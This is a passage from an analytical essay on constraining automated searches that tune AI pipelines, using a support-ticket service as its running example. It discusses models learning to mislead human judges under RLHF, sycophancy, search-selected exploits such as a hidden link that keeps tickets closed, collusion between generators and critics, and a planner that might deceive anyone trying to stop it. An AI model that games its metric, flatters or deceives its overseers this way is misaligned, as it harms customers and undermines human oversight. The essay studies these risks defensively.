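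A pipeline search already has most of these parts, since the proposer generates plans and the graders criticize them. Drexler expects opposing jobs, different training and limited communication to prevent generators and critics from colluding. These measures seem a reasonable defense against deliberate cooperation, but they do less to prevent shared mistakes, which require no cooperation. Kohli found such mistakes even among models from different families.

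### Advice that gains nothing from being accepted

An adviser that wants a result has a reason to manipulate the person it advises, because advice has no effect unless somebody follows it. Drexler's solution is to optimize advice for its results on the assumption that the client follows it. Let r be the gain if the company adopts a candidate and p the chance that it does. An adviser optimized for results maximizes p × r, while one optimized for results given adoption maximizes r alone. With invented numbers for the ticket service:

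| What the adviser presents | Gain if adopted (r) | Chance of adoption (p) | p × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better retrieval, with its extra cost stated plainly | 4 points | 50% | 2.0 |
| Better retrieval, with the cost played down | 4 points | 90% | 3.6 |
| A friendlier greeting, described with enthusiasm | 1 point | 95% | 0.95 |

An adviser optimized for results would play down the cost, and one optimized only for acceptance would recommend the greeting. An adviser optimized for r scores the same with either description of the better retriever. It has no incentive to mislead the manager, but also none to be accurate, so the company still needs to check its descriptions.

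The rule also doesn't fix a bad measure of r. If the company measures gains by the share of tickets that stay closed, the hidden link offers 13 points and ranks first. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding such options depends on the quality of the options and their assessment. He also expects competition to favor advisers whose messages appeal to people, much as it favors news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

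In a pipeline search, the rule means that no component should be rewarded for being chosen. The company could easily break it by accident, for example by telling the proposer which candidates the manager approved in the hope that it will learn the manager's tastes. The proposer may also learn which descriptions win approval. It would be safer to run every shortlisted candidate, including those the manager rejected, on the same development tickets and give the proposer only those results.

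### How much of the selecting a person does

One bit of selection cuts a set of candidates in half, so picking one candidate from 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the search narrows the 1,000 to a shortlist of five, it supplies

log₂(1,000/5) ≈ 7.6 bits

and the manager supplies at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. A manager who always accepts the top recommendation supplies none.

In the ticket service, the 10 exploits have the ten highest scores, so a shortlist of the top five contains nothing else. The manager can choose freely among five ways of making tickets hard to reopen. Other ways of drawing up the list leave more room for judgment:

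| How the company fills the shortlist | Selection by score | Chance of at least one exploit | Chance of at least one honest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest scores | 7.6 bits | 100% | 0% |
| Five at random from the top 200 | 2.3 bits | 23% | Nearly 100% |
| Five at random from all 1,000 | 0 bits | 5% | Nearly 100% |

The middle row combines a quantilizer with human choice, and the manager's choice can add as much selection as the score did. The danger is lower than 23%, because the manager would also have to miss the exploit and prefer it to the other options.

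A longer list would also give the manager more influence, but to supply half of the 10 bits, the manager would have to choose among about 32 candidates. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than five hours.

Bits measure how many candidates a step removes, not how well it chooses. For example, letting the manager answer "none of these" raises the maximum only from 2.3 bits to 2.6, but that answer is the only good one when all five candidates are exploits.

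### What to show the person choosing

The shortlist should contain different kinds of candidates, because five versions of one idea leave little to decide. In a talk about the services model, Drexler uses the deliberately hard example of military planning. Commanders would want several good plans with different trade-offs, not a system that guesses how they weigh the effect on enemy forces against civilian deaths and international opinion. A support manager could similarly see the cheapest acceptable pipeline, the most thorough one and the one whose tickets are easiest to reopen. A single score can't produce that list, so the company would have to group candidates by what they do before ranking them.

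The manager should also see some rejected candidates. If all five finalists have long signatures, a long signature looks normal. Comparing them with a rejected candidate that puts the link in the first line would lead the manager to ask why the finalists have long signatures, and the rejected candidate's lower score suggests that the scoring may favor them.

The manager learns more from differences in behavior than from differences in text, because one short instruction can alter every reply. The company could show the manager each candidate's replies to the same 20 complaints, along with any change in what the candidate may read, store or send. A summary written by the proposer is a poor substitute. Drexler suggests that a poor explanation is a good reason to reject a plan. This is sensible for a single plan, but over many rounds it also selects for persuasive explanations.

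None of this helps if the manager is rewarded for the same thing the search optimizes. A manager whose bonus depends on closed tickets may fully understand the hidden link and still approve it.

### How human judges go wrong

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking, a habit known as automation bias. A ranked shortlist encourages this, particularly if the top candidate has a number beside it and the manager is busy. People also approve flawed answers because they are assertive, flattering or long, according to earlier findings cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

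In their own experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes this worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually through a reward model. The team trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge 250 questions per task, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Students experienced in Python judged the programs, and they could run the code and write their own tests.

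Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, the share accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. That code was harder to read, so judges relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test a judge wrote.

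These results now need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the question-answering task. The reward model never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw so little of it that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but can hardly learn to answer correctly. Their full write-up reports that when they supplied the passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared.

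Even with the passages cut short, the newer model learned very little and didn't show the original pattern, so the missing passages weren't the only cause. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They still think the general risk is plausible, and note that optimizing on users' feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, the original team stands by its claim and says that withholding the passage imitates judges who have no time to check a long document.

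That disagreement suggests that a company choosing a pipeline should give the manager the actual replies and time to read them, so that the manager can favor what works. A manager who gets only a one-page summary and two minutes is in much the same position as the reward model without the passage, and will tend to favor whatever sounds convincing.

The error rates from before the disputed training are also discouraging. Those students accepted wrong programs about 30% of the time. If a manager missed exploits at the same rate, and the mistakes were independent, the manager would reject all five exploits on a shortlist only 17% of the time. Five versions of the same hidden link would probably be easier to reject, since noticing one would expose the rest.

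*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between approval and honesty in another RLHF experiment. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, but in tests set in a marketplace, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. All these experiments trained model weights. A search that edits prompts and never learns what the manager approved would be under much less pressure to exploit the manager's weaknesses.

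Sometimes a person has no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one set of human ratings received scores across the whole scale, and warns that the order in which options are shown can affect judgments. The company can check for this by showing the manager the same shortlist a week later in a different order. If the choice changes, the two candidates may be equally good, or the manager may be guessing.

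Discussing a candidate with the model that proposed it could make matters worse. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if each round of human input pushes a system toward agreement, oversight could worsen the problem it is meant to solve. For example, if a manager says "this one looks good to me", the model may just produce a better argument for that candidate.

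### Who approves what in current searches

In several prominent systems, people approve the setup, and the system then chooses among candidates by score. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. An archive keeps the versions that can still edit code, and later versions can branch from any of them. The system tests each version on a small set of coding tasks first, then tests the promising ones on larger sets. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a software benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

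The researchers chose the benchmark, confined the agents to a sandbox and imposed time limits. They also monitored scores and code changes, and kept the archive so they could trace any modification. They didn't deploy the resulting agents. This is meaningful oversight, but nobody had to approve a version before the next one built on it.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, divides the work in a similar way. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, initial code and an evaluator. The system then generates changes, scores them and returns only the top-ranked correct programs to its database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) adds that expert advice from the user helps shape the changes the model proposes. The person therefore strongly influences the direction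 of the search and what counts as success, but the system selects which programs to keep.

Most of the harness tools from 2026 don't require a person to make the final choice. Lee and colleagues' loop relies on scores, although a person could choose from the frontier it produces. In Wahi's production system, a model reviewed the patches. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* is closer to Drexler's proposal because it calls for a supervisor to review changes.

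People don't vote on individual candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine or AlphaEvolve, so neither has a human rejection rate to report. A company that asks people to choose should record how often they reject candidates. Forty approvals in a row could mean that the candidates are excellent or that nobody is reading them. Occasionally adding a known exploit to the shortlist would help show whether reviewers are reading the candidates.

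### Speed and cost

At ten minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 candidates would take 167 hours, while reviewing a shortlist of five would take 50 minutes. Drexler responds to the worry about speed by arguing that people needn't take part inside the fast loop. From outside it, they can guide research by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitor it for signs of danger, without having to delay the next round.

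But Drexler makes this argument for basic AI research, such as better algorithms and training methods, which needn't affect the world directly. The argument doesn't cover the development of applications, such as the ticket service, and Drexler expects many of those to need extensive human involvement. It still applies fairly well while candidates run only on stored tickets, because a bad candidate harms nobody. It stops applying when the company releases a candidate to customers, which is when a person's approval matters most.

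Having people approve every step also has a drawback besides slowness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, the line of versions that led to the best agent dipped in performance twice, at rounds 4 and 56. A reviewer who rejected every version that scored below its parent would have cut off that line. The run lasted about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round, so time for review wasn't the main obstacle.

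Review takes more time when a company has many pipelines. If it retunes 200 of them every week and looks at five candidates for each, it again has 1,000 candidates to review and needs more than four full-time reviewers. To limit how much people must review, Drexler suggests asking for their advice only when a model predicts that they would care about an action but can't reliably predict whether they would approve. That would work for a candidate that requests access to customers' accounts. It would probably miss the hidden link, because a model that classifies the change as a warmer sign-off would not flag it. Drexler concedes that such models can miss consequences that nobody predicted.

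A final choice also requires the search to end. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. By the time a person could compare the old version with the new one, the agent may already have used the new tools. People can still decide in advance which tools such an agent may create and what those tools may access, but then they are choosing a design space rather than a candidate.

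## The case that such constraints will fail or miss the danger

Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools before anyone can review them. Some sceptics expect competition to lead other systems to do the same, because they think companies will drop any limit that makes their pipelines slower or less capable. Another objection is that the limits would miss the main danger even if every company kept them, because the models inside a pipeline can already plan and pursue goals without any search.

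### Competition against restricted systems

Gwern makes the argument from competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay answers GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build AI as a tool. A tool works out which action scores best and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, and a person decides what to do. An agent carries out the action itself. Karnofsky's tool closely resembles a search that produces a shortlist for a manager.

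Gwern expects agents to replace tools partly because people are slow. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose each round of a search takes four hours, plus 50 minutes for a manager's review. Dropping the review makes rounds about 1.2 times as fast. If better models cut the search to 24 minutes, dropping the review makes rounds about three times as fast. Keeping the manager therefore slows the process by a larger factor as the models improve.

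People can also become the weakest part of the system. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that users never wanted advice in the first place, since a driver, for example, wants to arrive rather than to receive good directions.

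The essay's less familiar claim is that agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and how to design themselves. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern sees no principled difference between letting a program set a learning rate and letting it design the whole network. People make the larger choices themselves only while search can't handle them. By the same reasoning, a company that lets a program tune its prompts would go on to let it tune workflows and then code. Gwern imagines a service where customers upload data and a measure of loss in money, and a network designs the system for them, which is close to what pipeline optimizers now do.

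Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. Similarly, widening a search's design space can't lower the best available score. Wahi showed that it also can't shrink the worst-case gap between score and quality. A restriction can thus lower both the worst possible harm and the best possible score, and a company competing on the score will mostly notice the lower score.

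The proof doesn't show the loss is large, since the restricted space may still contain the best candidate. It also assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, as Gwern acknowledges. A search with a fixed budget may do worse in the larger space, because it has more bad candidates to rule out. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but holds that "the pressure will always be there".

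Someone who works in high-frequency trading, one of Gwern's main examples, drew a different lesson from it in an online reply. Trading firms run some of the most autonomous AI in use, but they tightly limit the actions it can take. If that is typical, competition removes the person from the loop sooner than it removes limits on permissions. Of the proposed constraints, the manager's final choice would then be the most likely to fail, and a fixed cap on what the pipeline may access would be among the least likely.

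### Objections to the services model

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that powerful services in Drexler's model are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas throughout writing the comments, and he doubts that separate services could share such an impression. Requiring people to understand each module's role would therefore be very uncompetitive, which directly challenges the use of local specifications.

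Ngo thinks that even if services come first, they could turn into something like an agent in two ways. First, once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and the combined system may receive an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Second, the overseer, which is the service that chooses and combines the others, could use bounded modules to pursue a goal if it had one. It would need a broad understanding of the world and perhaps very long episodes. Pipeline optimizers are limited overseers of this kind, although most stop when their budget runs out.

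Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, questioned Drexler's claim that building a general agent would take conceptual breakthroughs that services don't need. Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair internet access. Rohin Shah, who had written a summary of Drexler's report, replied that neither service would be optimizing for the long term. Dai answered that a plan to cure cancer could still include deceiving anyone who might stop it. A person could read the plan and reject it, Dai argued, but a developer in a hurry would remove the human review and tune the planner to write for machines. Shah conceded that dangerous subgoals could appear in the plan, but thought they would be easier to deal with there than inside a single opaque agent.

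Shah also expects unified systems to overtake structured ones on any given task, given enough data, computing power and model capacity, while structured systems move on to harder tasks. But this prediction is about tasks like those in training, and Shah thinks structured systems cope better with unfamiliar conditions. A company that expects its customers' problems to change therefore has a reason to keep separate modules, even if they score lower today.

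### Agency that comes with the model

The other objection starts from how little a developer has to add to a current model. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a coding agent made of a two-sentence system prompt, a task template, one tool for running commands and a loop. It has no stored memories or advice on how to test its work, and the model supplies the planning.

Such agents perform well. For example, mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines, does about as well on software tasks as much larger harnesses. The figures below come from two 2026 papers: *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, and *SWE-Serve*, which tests work on the software that runs AI models.

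| Source and model | mini-SWE-agent | Larger harness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% (OpenHands) |
| SWE-Serve, GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| SWE-Serve, Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

SWE-Serve has only 53 tasks, so its smaller difference is weak evidence. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, similarly found that neither product did better than METR's default harnesses with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, measured by the length of task a model can complete. One of those harnesses just lets the model act, see the result and act again. Changing the model matters much more. In the survey, mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

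On this view, the ability to pursue goals comes from training the model. Gwern once thought the risk of a system trained only to predict coming to act as an agent was mostly theoretical, but stopped thinking so after seeing how well GPT-3 imitated agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training models to be more effective also makes them more driven, and that developers want this because their users do.

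Suppose the ticket company, instead of running a search, gives one general model access to the mailbox and tells it to keep tickets closed. The model might on its own think of hiding the reopening link, and could try something else if that stopped working. Choosing at random among candidates or stopping the search early would not prevent this, because there is no search.

This objection is strong, but most of the evidence for it comes from coding, and the harness matters more elsewhere. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on GAIA, a test for general assistants, in which changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 28 points. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which more capable models gained less from the harness on bug fixes but more on open-ended work in a code repository. A support service that runs for months may be more like the open-ended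 work.

To steer toward an outcome across many separate tickets, rather than just complete each one, a model needs something that lasts from one ticket to the next, and an automated search may well add it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, reports that long-term memory contributed the most to the improvement in a harness evolved by AHE, at 5.6 points, while the system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. A search that selects on the score would therefore tend to add long-term memory, which lets a capable model adapt its behavior over time.

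### How supporters reply

In a 2023 retrospective on the services model, Drexler conceded that language models had turned out very differently than expected and made general agents easier to build than the original report suggested. Drexler also conceded that dangerous agents could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably, since a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a power-seeking one. Drexler added that people use models more as they become cheaper and more capable, so total resource consumption can rise even as each system becomes more efficient.

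Drexler still thinks the services model describes current practice well, because developers use prompts, training and limited tools to adapt general models to focused roles. In this account, a broad model makes specialization easier. Drexler knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than an equally capable system of task-focused parts, and considered the agent strictly riskier. After these concessions, the case for services is that they are a safer way to do the same work, with more places for people to inspect and correct it, but there is no longer much assurance that nobody will build a unified agent.

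What buyers want partly determines whether companies choose the safer way. A company buying a ticket service wants predictable replies at a predictable cost, and it will be held responsible for the service's mistakes. *Harness Engineering* offers some indirect support for this. It suggests that beyond a fairly low level of complexity, further work on a harness improves safety, ease of use and extensibility more than task completion. Developers keep doing that work, presumably because their customers value those improvements.

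However, buyers can reward only the reliability they can see. The company paying for the service sees the share of tickets that stay closed, but the hidden link harms its customers. A vendor that removed the exploit might look worse than one that kept it. Buyers' preferences therefore support limits on spending and obvious errors better than limits on harm to other people.

A constraint can also be useful without being sufficient. Some of the proposed limits apply to the running pipeline as well as to the search. For example, a rule that the sender can use only one approved address holds whether an attempt to change the address comes from an optimizer or from the drafter's own planning.

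The value of limiting only the search depends on how much of the danger comes from searching. Ngo calculates, in discussing where safety researchers should work, that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. Similarly, even a nearly perfect limit on pipeline search would achieve little if most of the danger came from the models. It could also do harm if a company relaxed its controls on what those models may access because the limit was in place.

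### Rules that might require limits

Regulation could stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones by imposing the same restrictions on all of them. A limited search of US federal proposals from 2026 found none that specifically restricts automated pipeline search, but it did not cover state laws, the EU's AI Act, technical standards or developers' own safety frameworks.

The closest proposals concern what AI can do or whether it improves itself. In September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that has not become law. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.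 It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process.

The summary doesn't mention pipeline search, but the ban it describes includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach the prohibited level. That might cover a model that needs only a better harness, but it probably wouldn't cover a search that tunes an ordinary ticket service.

Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, citing CNBC, that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill, with criminal penalties, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The bill's reach would depend on how it defined self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, fits the term much more clearly than an optimizer that rewords a drafter's prompt.

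Without a rule, a company's decision to limit its search depends on what the limits cost and what they prevent. Sceptics and supporters disagree on three questions of fact:

- **How much gain do the limits give up?** Gwern's argument needs the loss to be large enough for competitors to exploit. If a small, restricted search captures most of the improvement, companies have much less reason to abandon it.
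- **What does selection on outcomes produce?** It may produce pipelines that pursue goals, or mostly exploits and overfitting. If goal pursuit comes almost entirely from the model, limits on the search address a smaller problem than their supporters fear.
- **Which signal should the search select on?** Live results come closer to what buyers want, but they let the search gain by changing what customers do. Frozen tests prevent that, though they may leave out much of what the service is for.

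## How much of the gain survives a small search

One way to measure what a limit costs is the share of the gain that a restricted search keeps:

share kept = (restricted score − starting score) ÷ (unrestricted score − starting score)

Suppose the ticket service solves 60% of problems before tuning, 68% after a search over prompts, and 70% after a search over all its code. The prompt search achieves 80% of the full search's gain, and a competitor who searched all the code would be only two points ahead. In published experiments, the share of the gain that survives a smaller search ranges from none to all, depending mainly on the task.

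### When the full search gains nothing

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether searching over harnesses beats simply trying each task several times. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected set of 89 computer-terminal tasks, and a starting harness with a single tool for running commands. They spent the same budget, five rounds, in four ways:

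- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts at a task and picks one.
- Sequential refinement has each attempt build on the one before.
- Harness evolution uses AHE to rewrite one harness for all the tasks.
- Harness scaling rewrites a separate harness for each task.

These are the average scores for three models:

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
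| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The 82.0 slightly overstates how well sampling would do on a ticket service, because sampling used the tests to pick the final answer, and a ticket service has no test that identifies the right reply. But sampling also won without tests, when the model had to choose among its own attempts. The better argument for harness evolution is that a company pays for it once, while sampling multiplies the cost of every future ticket.

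That argument requires the tuned harness to do better on new tasks, and in Wang and colleagues' test it didn't. They tuned on 45 tasks, chose a harness using 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after tuning. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4. A test of 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points, but there is no sign of a large one. The researchers suggest that a capable model with a command line needs little else for these tasks, which fits the strong results of mini-SWE-agent. Limiting the search sacrifices almost no performance in such a case.

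Wang and colleagues at the optimizer company RELAI got less clear-cut results on hard tasks from the previous version of the benchmark. On the larger task set, where GEPA's overgrown prompt had failed to help, a code search with Meta-Harness reached 68.2%, ahead of GEPA. After a second round of tuning on all the tasks, the order reversed, with GEPA at 72.7% and Meta-Harness at 59.1%. The percentages are consistent with 22 tasks run twice, so we can't tell from them which search is better.

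### When the pipeline lacks a step

Prompt tuning can't add a missing step to a pipeline. In *FAPO*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent tune multi-step pipelines on six benchmarks, using three models on each. The agent edited prompts first and could change settings or structure only after prompt edits seemed insufficient and the records of each step pointed to a structural cause.

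On four of the six benchmarks, the agent changed only prompts, so a ban on structural changes would not have reduced its gains. One of these was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Two prompt rules, which told the model to answer briefly and never decline, raised one model's rate of exact matches in validation from 39.2% to 70.3%.

The other two benchmarks required structural changes to the pipeline. For HoVer, which tests checking claims against evidence scattered across Wikipedia, the agent added one or two rounds of retrieval. For IFBench, which tests following precise instructions such as formatting rules, it added ordinary code to enforce them. FAPO beat GEPA in all six of these comparisons, by 33.8 points on average.

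Some of FAPO's lead may have nothing to do with structure, because GEPA is a different optimizer rather than FAPO's own prompt stage. That share is probably small, since FAPO led by only 4.3 points on average where both changed only prompts. GEPA gained 18.5 points over the untuned pipelines on the two benchmarks and FAPO gained 52.2, so prompt search kept about 35% of the gain. FAPO's results varied widely between runs, partly because some runs never found the structural change. IFBench may also exaggerate the benefit, since it scores only whether a reply follows the instructions, and code can enforce that without improving the reply.

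Both additions, another retrieval round and a format checker, are easy to describe in advance. Limiting the search to a list of approved modules that included them might have kept most of the gain without letting the search change all of the code.

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an optimizer may change the prompts, stored knowledge, control code and settings around a small model with fixed weights. It accepts a change only if the new part actually runs and the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Success rates on tasks withheld from the search rose on all seven benchmarks, by 5.1 to 15.4 points, and six of the gains were statistically significant. *Raven* (2026), a later report from the same company, EverMind AI, repeats these results, so it isn't a second confirmation.

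The model's most common failure was to use up its reasoning allowance and return nothing. GEPA worked on this for 47 rounds on coding problems without beating its starting prompt. A small piece of code helped by turning off extended reasoning after such a failure. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, GEPA gained 2.8 points, which could be chance, and HarnessBank gained 15.4.

That comparison favors HarnessBank, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed its changes, while the small model itself proposed GEPA's. The small model also proposed the changes for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could rewrite its own code freely. It gained 10.7 points on AppWorld, but on competition mathematics it selected a harness that was 1.1 points worse than the original. A larger design space evidently isn't enough if the search can select a worse harness because of a lucky run.

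In Evo-Bench, too, the gain depended on what the starting harness lacked. The harness had little more than a command line at first. GPT-5.6 Sol's changes, which included new tools for searching and reading web pages, raised the score on web-search tasks from 11.7 to 44.5. On office tasks, which need specialized procedures, the score rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. Huang and colleagues selected tasks that respond to changes in the harness, so ordinary tasks would probably gain less.

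The researchers' cost figures are encouraging for companies that want to limit spending on the search. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16.6 points overall and cost more than $500 in model fees. GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points for under $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points, 57% of the best result, for less than $1. Each figure comes from a single run by a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how one model's gain changes with its budget. When the researchers gave two of the models more time and more rounds, the scores kept rising.

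### When the task is unfamiliar

Limits seem to reduce performance much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions. A player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many levels the player completes and how efficiently, compared with people. Wang and colleagues, the group that questioned the Terminal-Bench gains, ran 25 of these games with three versions of a harness called VISTA. The harness stayed fixed in the first version, the agent could update only its memory in the second, and it could also change its skills, tools and control code in the third. The agent made these changes while playing, within a limit of 2,000 actions.

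| Model | Fixed harness | Memory only | Everything | Share kept by memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 | 28% |

The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive frames and marking routes. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed harness, 1.5 with memory alone and 100 with full freedom to adapt.

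The results vary a lot between games. With Claude Opus 4.8, memory alone did at least as well as full freedom in 10 of the 25 games, and four games account for about 70% of the difference between the two averages. Another set of games could give quite different shares.

Each harness was also used for only one game, so this experiment is about adapting during a task rather than producing a pipeline that a company can inspect and reuse. The equivalent for the ticket service would be a pipeline that changes itself while it works, as Live-SWE-Agent does.

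Wang and colleagues found smaller gains on EdgeBench, where agents worked on games for 12 hours. Compared with refining solutions under a fixed harness, adapting the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The agents could change anything, but mostly changed memory. This makes it harder to find a safe limit that keeps most of the gain, because memory is also what would let a ticket service learn which customers give up.

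The setup still matters with better models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. These two scores aren't enough to determine how much of the 29.7-point difference a smaller adaptation would have produced.

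### When the larger search's gain is partly false

The share kept makes a small search look worse than it is if the large search owes its score to overfitting. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate the parts of a gain as follows:

1. They give the original harness as much computing as the tuned one, for example by running it ten times and taking a vote. Any improvement counts as the effect of extra computing.
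2. They remove shortcuts from the tuned harness that exploit peculiarities of the benchmark. The resulting drop counts as overfitting.
3. They treat the rest as an upper limit on real improvement, since some shortcuts may have escaped notice.

Across 21 cases with statistically significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for other causes. In an extreme case, Meta-Harness produced a 503-line program for simulated household tasks that solved every task used in the search without calling the language model.

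The same experiments allow a comparison between a large and a small design space. Meta-Harness can rewrite any of the harness code, while another optimizer, SkillOpt, edits only a document of advice for the model. The table gives each optimizer's gain on the search tasks, followed by the most of that gain that could be real improvement.

| Task and model | All code | Advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, Qwen3.5-4B | 60.0, at most 4 real | 46.2, at most 26 real |
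| Research mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B | 51.4, at most 6 real | 45.7, at most 5 real |
| Software issues, Qwen3-4B | 27.1, at most 15 real | 10.4, at most 10 real |
| Creative associations, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.9, at most 19 real | No significant gain |

The first three rows are in percentage points and the last is in the benchmark's own units. Editing advice keeps 77% of the apparent gain on household tasks, where it may well produce more real improvement than rewriting code, but it keeps none of the gain on creative associations. Five of the 16 code searches ended with a harness that did worse than the original on held-out tasks, and none of the six advice searches did.

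The small search space didn't prevent overfitting, however. In 21 of the 35 mathematics questions used for the search, the correct answer was the same odd claim, that another option was right but a stronger result could be proved. Both optimizers learned to choose it.

### New abilities or existing ones

A small change may be enough if the model can already do the task but does it unreliably. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested how often this is the case by comparing the success rate on a single attempt with the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts. If only the single-attempt rate rises, tuning has made an existing ability more reliable. If the share of tasks solved at least once also rises, the system can now solve tasks that it could rarely or never solve before.

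On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges, tuning raised the single-attempt success rate by 25.1 points but raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts by only 3 points. Of the 25.1 points, 21 came from tasks that the untuned system already solved some of the time. The tuned system beat an untuned model six times its size by 16 points with one attempt, but fell 4 points behind it with 64 attempts.

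Tuning helped more on tasks that involve looking things up. In one HotpotQA example, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never reached the necessary page in 128 attempts. The tuned harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On the hardest questions, though, tuning barely increased the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. The tuned systems solved 71% to 73%, compared with 71% before tuning and 78% for a larger untuned model.

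This helps explain the FAPO results. Two short rules were enough when the model knew the answer but gave it in the wrong form, while HoVer needed more retrieval because the evidence never reached the model.

### Tuning prompts or a few numbers

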